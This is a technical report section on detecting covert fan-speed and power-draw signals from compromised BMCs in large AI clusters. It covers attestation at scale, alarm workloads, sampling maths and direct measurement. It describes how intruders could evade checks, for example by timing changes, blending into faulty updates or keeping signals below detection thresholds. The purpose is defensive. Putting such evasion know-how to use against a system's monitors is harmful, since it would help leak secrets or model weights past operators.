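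An operator can check a setting independently by reading its value from the component that enforces it, through a route the BMC does not control. For example, the operator could read a processor's frequency limit both from the host and through the BMC, and investigate if the two values differed. An intruder would then have to compromise both the host and the BMC to hide a change. The check is weaker against malware that has used root access on the host to take over the BMC.

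Attesting fan settings requires extra hardware because the BMC normally controls the only path to the fans. With a separate fan controller, the server's root of trust could read the speed table and lock state directly, then sign both. This would be much better evidence than a BMC report, but it would not show that the motor was turning at the right speed. For that, the root of trust would also need its own connection to the fan's speed sensor.

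A microphone could check the fan's speed from outside. A seven-blade fan at 6,000 revolutions per minute produces a tone at 700 Hz, and a 1% change in speed moves the tone by 7 Hz. Half a second of sound is enough to separate tones about 2 Hz apart, so a microphone beside one fan could in principle detect a signal as small and slow as the one in *SpiralSpy*. In a rack with dozens of fans, the tones would overlap. Even an uncompromised control program makes small corrections about ten times a second, so the operator would first have to record how much a healthy fan varies.

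Power metering is harder because workload signals can be much faster. Ji and colleagues made a GPU's power draw swing up to 6,000 times a second, and a meter would need more than 12,000 readings a second to capture those swings. A fast enough meter on the server's supply cable could detect the swings that reach the mains, but the operator would still have to distinguish a hidden signal from a job's normal variation. A signed copy of the power limit would not help with that.

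## Checking firmware and settings on tens of thousands of nodes

Large AI clusters can have tens of thousands of nodes, so checks on their firmware and settings have to run automatically and raise few false alarms. In a 2019 research prototype, attesting a server's startup added little time. Large cloud companies now attest whole fleets but publish few figures, and they describe firmware checks in much more detail than settings checks.

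### Bolted, a prototype from 2019

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a design for a bare-metal cloud, which rents out whole physical servers. Bolted is meant to let customers check a server before trusting it with data. A newly rented server starts in an "airlock", a network that keeps it apart from other servers, while a verifier uses the server's TPM to attest the host's startup firmware and software. If the server passes, it joins the customer's network; otherwise it goes into a pool of rejected machines.

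The researchers timed this on a Dell server with LinuxBoot, open-source firmware that replaces part of the usual startup code. The server was ready in under three minutes without attestation and under four with it. It took about seven minutes with ordinary firmware, attestation, and disk and network encryption. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same prototype, reports preparing 16 servers at once in around eight minutes.

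Bolted could also keep checking a server while it ran. When the researchers started an unapproved script, the verifier detected the script in under a second, and the system cut the server off from the other servers in about three seconds.

The largest test used 16 servers. They had no hardware TPM, so the researchers emulated one, including its delays. Startup became substantially slower when the test grew from eight servers to 16, partly because the prototype could attest only one server at a time.

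Bolted did not attest the BMC, which Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues listed among the processors it did not protect. They wrote that no standard, working method existed for attesting the firmware of parts such as GPUs and network cards to an outside party. They also excluded attacks based on power and noise. A server could therefore have passed every check while an altered BMC varied the server's fan speeds.

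Standards have since begun to fill this gap. The Open Compute Project released its attestation specification for server components in November 2020 and added a profile for SPDM in June 2023. Its newer S.O.L.I.D. requirements are stricter, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. They require rollback protection and a root of trust that measures the firmware and makes the result available through SPDM 1.5 or later. SPDM 1.5 had still not been released in August 2026, so servers already installed are unlikely to comply.

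### What large operators report

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, is one of the fullest accounts from an operator. Many of Google's servers contain several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card. Just before giving a server work, Google's job scheduler challenges all of its roots of trust and compares the answers with a signed policy written for that machine. The BMC may carry the messages, but it does not decide the result. A server that fails gets no customer jobs, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software.

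According to Google's *Boot integrity*, Google ties each machine's credentials to approved firmware and software versions, so a machine that boots anything else cannot use its credentials. Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture* also describes a chip that sits between the BMC and its boot flash, in much the same position as the AST1060.

Google attributes most attestation failures to bugs in software rollouts, and it automatically stops a rollout when failures rise. It does not state how many machines it attests, how long a check takes or what share of machines fail.

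Microsoft says its Azure cloud has millions of servers, with thousands more joining every day and thousands undergoing maintenance. It verifies each server before the server accepts customers' work. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a security chip that checks the firmware of server components against a list of authorized versions and reports to the service that admits servers. Microsoft also expects servers to repeat the process periodically so that it can detect an unauthorized motherboard swap.

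Other operators use Keylime, the open-source attestation software that Bolted used. Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM was using it in its cloud to check hosts continuously, was withdrawing any that failed, and planned to roll it out to the whole fleet. They did not give the number of hosts.

In Keylime's original design, the verifier contacts every server in turn, which takes more connections as the fleet grows. Red Hat's *Agent-driven attestation* (2026) describes a newer mode in which each server sends its own reports. The verifier can spread out the load by setting when each server reports next, and the operator can add more verifiers. At the 60-second interval in Red Hat's example, 25,000 nodes would send about 417 reports a second.

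A single wrong setting can cause a false alarm on every node. According to Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*, a verifier in this mode treats a server as timed out after five "quote intervals", which are two seconds each by default, or ten seconds in total. An operator whose servers report once a minute would apparently have to lengthen that interval to keep the verifier from treating healthy servers as timed out.

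NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a managed service that draws on the company's experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs, checks that drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent across a GPU fleet. BIOS settings can include processor power limits, so the service comes closer to checking an emanation control than most of the other systems do. However, it collects its data through an agent on the host, and malware with root access could tamper with that agent. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the attestation feature supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs, so a cluster with older Hopper boards would need another way to attest them.

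*Automated Bare-Metal Remediation*, by Cloudflare engineers Ajah and Zantedeschi, describes detecting compromised firmware at this scale as a solved problem, but not recovering from it. A server that fails a startup check typically stays out of use until someone repairs it by hand, and BMC interfaces differ too much between manufacturers for one automatic repair process to work on all of them. The claim about detection holds better for startup firmware than for fan tables, which most attestation systems do not appear to measure.

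There appear to be no published failure rates or response times for BMC attestation on a fleet of tens of thousands of nodes.

### Keeping the reference values correct

A verifier needs a correct reference value for every firmware version that may legitimately be running. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 post by a practitioner, gives an example of how these values multiply. A host with three possible firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial disk images can start in 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 ways, and five such server models bring the total to 360. The order in which a host starts its parts can also vary, which changes the final hash even when the software is identical.

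The number of reference values grows much more slowly when each component signs its own measurements. Suppose a node has 12 components, each with three approved versions. The verifier needs 36 reference values if it checks the components separately, but a single hash covering all 12 could have 3¹², or 531,441, correct values. This is another reason to measure a fan table separately.

NVIDIA publishes reference values for much of the firmware in its newest racks. According to Unmitigated Risk, most manufacturers don't publish values for host startup, and there is no public database of them. Operators usually record the measurements of a server they believe is clean and use those as the reference. If someone has already altered that server's firmware, the altered firmware becomes the approved version.

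Many verifiers read the log of individual startup measurements instead of comparing final hashes. They check that the log reproduces the signed hash, then apply rules to each entry, such as requiring the firmware version to be on the approved list. This works better when firmware is updated, but some manufacturers do not document their log formats.

Updates also leave a fleet with mixed versions. Meta (2024) lists more than 30 maintenance operations and more than 50 components that it updates on its AI training servers. It upgrades the lower-level components in stages, so old and new versions have to work side by side. In a Stanford lecture on security at very large operators, Rohatgi notes that several such changes are always under way.

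During a rollout, the verifier has to accept both the old and the new version somewhere in the fleet. If it accepts both everywhere, an intruder could return an updated BMC to the old version without causing a mismatch. Google avoids this with a separate policy for each machine that lists the version the machine should have. Each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke, which stops someone from presenting an old policy along with the old firmware.

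According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), unexpected operating system updates made healthy servers fail Keylime's checks in experiments. The experiments also revealed five ways for attackers to evade its checks on running software.

Repairs change a node's identity as well as its firmware. If each of 25,000 nodes had one attested part replaced every two years, technicians would make about 34 swaps a day. Each new part has a different signing key, so the node fails attestation until someone updates its record. A replacement motherboard usually has the manufacturer's default fan settings, so an operator who relies on pinned fans has to restore the setting before the node handles secrets again.

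An operator of 25,000 nodes with 12 attesting components each has to track 300,000 signing keys and their certificates. Google stores the keys for checking its policies and the list of revoked policies on the verifier's own machine, so a check does not depend on an outside service. *Securing Meta's Production PKI Credentials* (Smith, 2025) describes how Meta limits the damage from stolen credentials in a related system by keeping private keys in TPMs and tying each credential to one host's network address.

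NVIDIA runs online services that verify GPUs, supply reference values and report revoked certificates. A cluster with no outside connection can't reach them, so its operators have to run their own verifier and bring in new reference values and revocation lists by hand.

### The number of alarms

Suppose a cluster has 25,000 nodes with 12 attesting components each, and one report in 10,000 has a mismatch that no known update or repair explains. Nobody has published such a rate, so this figure is only an assumption. One round of checks produces 300,000 reports and 30 investigations. If each investigation takes two hours and staff work eight-hour days, the workload is as follows:

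| Schedule | Reports per day | Investigations per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node, every hour | 7,200,000 | 720 | 180 |
| Every node, once a day | 300,000 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Every node, once a week | 42,900 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 nodes a day | 12,000 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Few operators would employ 180 people to investigate mismatches. To keep an hourly schedule with 30 investigations a day, the operator would have to reduce unexplained mismatches to one in 240,000 reports. Rohatgi points out more generally that staff time limits how many manual interventions an operator can make.

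The table probably overstates the work, because mismatches often share a cause. If a faulty update makes 2,000 BMCs fail the check, staff can investigate one of them and correct the reference value for all. Grouping alarms by board and firmware version would save much of the effort. But a BMC altered by an intruder might look like part of the same faulty update, so staff should confirm that every node in the group reports the same unexpected hash.

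Operators can also reduce the number of reports by having each node check its own components. In an IETF draft (2025), a node compares its measurements with a set of policies and sends one signed result. The example cluster would then send 25,000 reports per round instead of 300,000. The operator would have to trust whatever does the local checking, so the BMC's main firmware should not do it.

Checking a random sample is cheaper, but it is a poor way to find a few compromised nodes. If s of N nodes are in the sample and k nodes are bad, the chance of including at least one bad node is approximately

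P = 1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ.

If one node in a fleet of 25,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has a 4% chance of including it. With ten bad nodes, the chance of including at least one is about 34%. An operator who drew a new random sample every day would need 17 days for an even chance of finding the single bad node. Checking 1,000 nodes a day without repeats would cover the whole fleet in 25 days. The order should be random so that an intruder can't predict when a node will be checked.

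Sampling works well for finding widespread mistakes. If an update had reset the fan table on a tenth of the nodes, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them.

Operators can also check machines during maintenance, but reaching every machine this way is slow. Meta (2025) tests for faulty hardware during firmware upgrades and repairs, and takes 45 to 60 days to cover its fleet. An operator who attested BMCs only during maintenance could leave a compromised one in use for up to two months.

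Settings need more frequent checks than firmware. If an intruder reverses a change after six minutes, an hourly reading has a one-in-ten chance of catching it. A reading every five minutes would always catch it, as long as the BMC reported the setting correctly. Checking one fan setting that often on 25,000 nodes produces 7.2 million readings a day, or about 83 a second. A computer can easily compare that many values if every node should have the same value.

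Uniform settings also let the operator look for nodes that differ from the rest. This would not work against an intruder who used the provisioning software to change every node at once, so the operator needs to keep the approved value on a system that the provisioning software can't change.

Locking a setting in hardware would reduce the need for these readings. Dhar and colleagues simulated their design for protecting accelerators and found that one trusted controller supported 912 nodes. At that ratio, a cluster of 25,000 such nodes would need 28 controllers. The simulation measured the controller's capacity for ordinary AI workloads and did not test whether it could hold a fan or power setting.

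### When a node fails during a training job

In synchronous training, many nodes work on the same model and exchange results at every step, so the whole job waits if one node stops. Operators regularly save the job's state in a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the node and restart the job from the last checkpoint.

An operator can't stop jobs automatically on a mismatch until false alarms are rare. If a job uses all 25,000 nodes and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, stopping it at a random moment loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 6,250 node-hours, plus restart time. At the assumed rate of 30 unexplained mismatches an hour, spread evenly, the job would have to stop every two minutes and never reach a checkpoint.

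The operator can instead let the job continue to the next checkpoint and then swap in a spare node. If the alarm is real, this gives the intruder up to 30 more minutes, in which even a fan signal could send a 256-bit encryption key. The operator could replace a key that might have leaked, but could not do the same for stolen model weights.

The response should therefore depend on the type of mismatch. The verifier can first repeat the request, which rules out failures caused by a lost message. If the BMC is running an older approved release, the node can probably wait for the checkpoint, unless that release has a serious flaw. An unknown firmware hash on a node that holds valuable secrets is a better reason to stop the job immediately.

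Operators already have procedures for handling failed nodes. Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) lists GPUs that the host can no longer detect, memory errors and faulty network cables among the most common failures. Meta tracks components with repeated memory errors and returns them to the manufacturer when the errors exceed a threshold. An operator could also use its spare nodes and restart procedures when a node fails attestation, but staff should save a copy of the suspect firmware before replacing it, because they may otherwise destroy the only evidence of how the intruder got in.

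Google checks a server just before it receives work, but this is less effective for a job that lasts for weeks, because the result gets older as the job runs. The BMC is a separate computer, so the operator can attest it during the job. If a GPU has to be reset for a fresh measurement, the operator must wait for a break in the job.

### Measuring the fans and power directly

Altered firmware may give false readings, so an operator can also measure the fans and power with instruments that the BMC does not control. There appear to be no published tests of such instruments as a check on emanation controls across a cluster, so the estimates here rest on assumptions about the hardware.

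Many clusters already collect related data. NVIDIA designed its fleet software to track power spikes, hotspots and airflow problems in order to save energy and prevent failures. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reports that the software collects power and temperature readings. These readings pass through an agent on the host, so malware there could alter them.

A rack power meter is more independent if it has its own network. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the BMCs' management network also connects to the power shelves, so an intruder who took over a BMC might also be able to attack the shelves' meters.

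One meter for a whole rack would miss many signals. If a rack draws 100 kilowatts and malware varies one GPU's power by 500 watts, the total changes by only 0.5%. A meter that takes one reading a second cannot capture signals faster than half a cycle a second, so it is far too slow for the GPU signal that Xiao and colleagues sent. It would also miss any signals that capacitors smooth out before they reach the meter.

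A separate fast meter for each node would solve some of these problems. At 12,000 readings a second, about the minimum needed to capture the fastest GPU power swings that Ji and colleagues produced, 25,000 meters would generate 300 million readings a second, or 600 megabytes a second at two bytes each. Having each meter analyze its own readings and send only alarms would be more practical.

Synchronous training makes it easier to tell a signal from normal variation, because nodes doing the same work should show similar power patterns at the same time. A node that differs from its neighbours is worth inspecting, though it may have a failing part or a different share of the work. The comparison is less useful on a cluster that runs many small, unrelated jobs.

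Fan speed is easier to measure. Most server fans send electrical pulses as they turn, normally to the BMC. A separate circuit could read the same wire, as long as the BMC could not alter the circuit's output. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a fan that gives two pulses per revolution sends 200 pulses a second. A 1% change in speed, about the size of the signal in *SpiralSpy*, adds or removes two pulses a second. Counting pulses for one second would barely show this change, but timing the gaps between them is much more precise. An average taken over a minute could miss the signal completely, because the fan might spend equal time above and below its target speed.

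With six fans in each node, the cluster would have 150,000 fans to monitor, and the sensors would not detect signals sent through power draw.

Microphones need no wiring inside the servers, and one could cover a whole rack. But in a rack with 18 such nodes, it would have to separate the overlapping tones of 108 fans from each other and from the noise of air conditioning and people working nearby.

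A microphone or fast power meter that can detect a covert signal can also receive one, so an intruder with access to its recordings would no longer need to bring a receiver into the room. The recordings should stay inside the isolated site, on a network that the servers and BMCs cannot reach.

Every instrument also has a smallest change that it can detect, and an intruder can try to stay below it. A weaker signal carries less data. By Shannon's formula, the maximum rate of a noisy channel is

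C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is in bits a second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the intruder's receiver. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, halving its amplitude cuts the maximum rate to about a quarter. A monitor can therefore limit how fast data leaks, even if it can't rule out a leak. To find that limit, the operator could run harmless test signals on a few nodes, during normal work, and make them weaker until the monitor no longer detects them.
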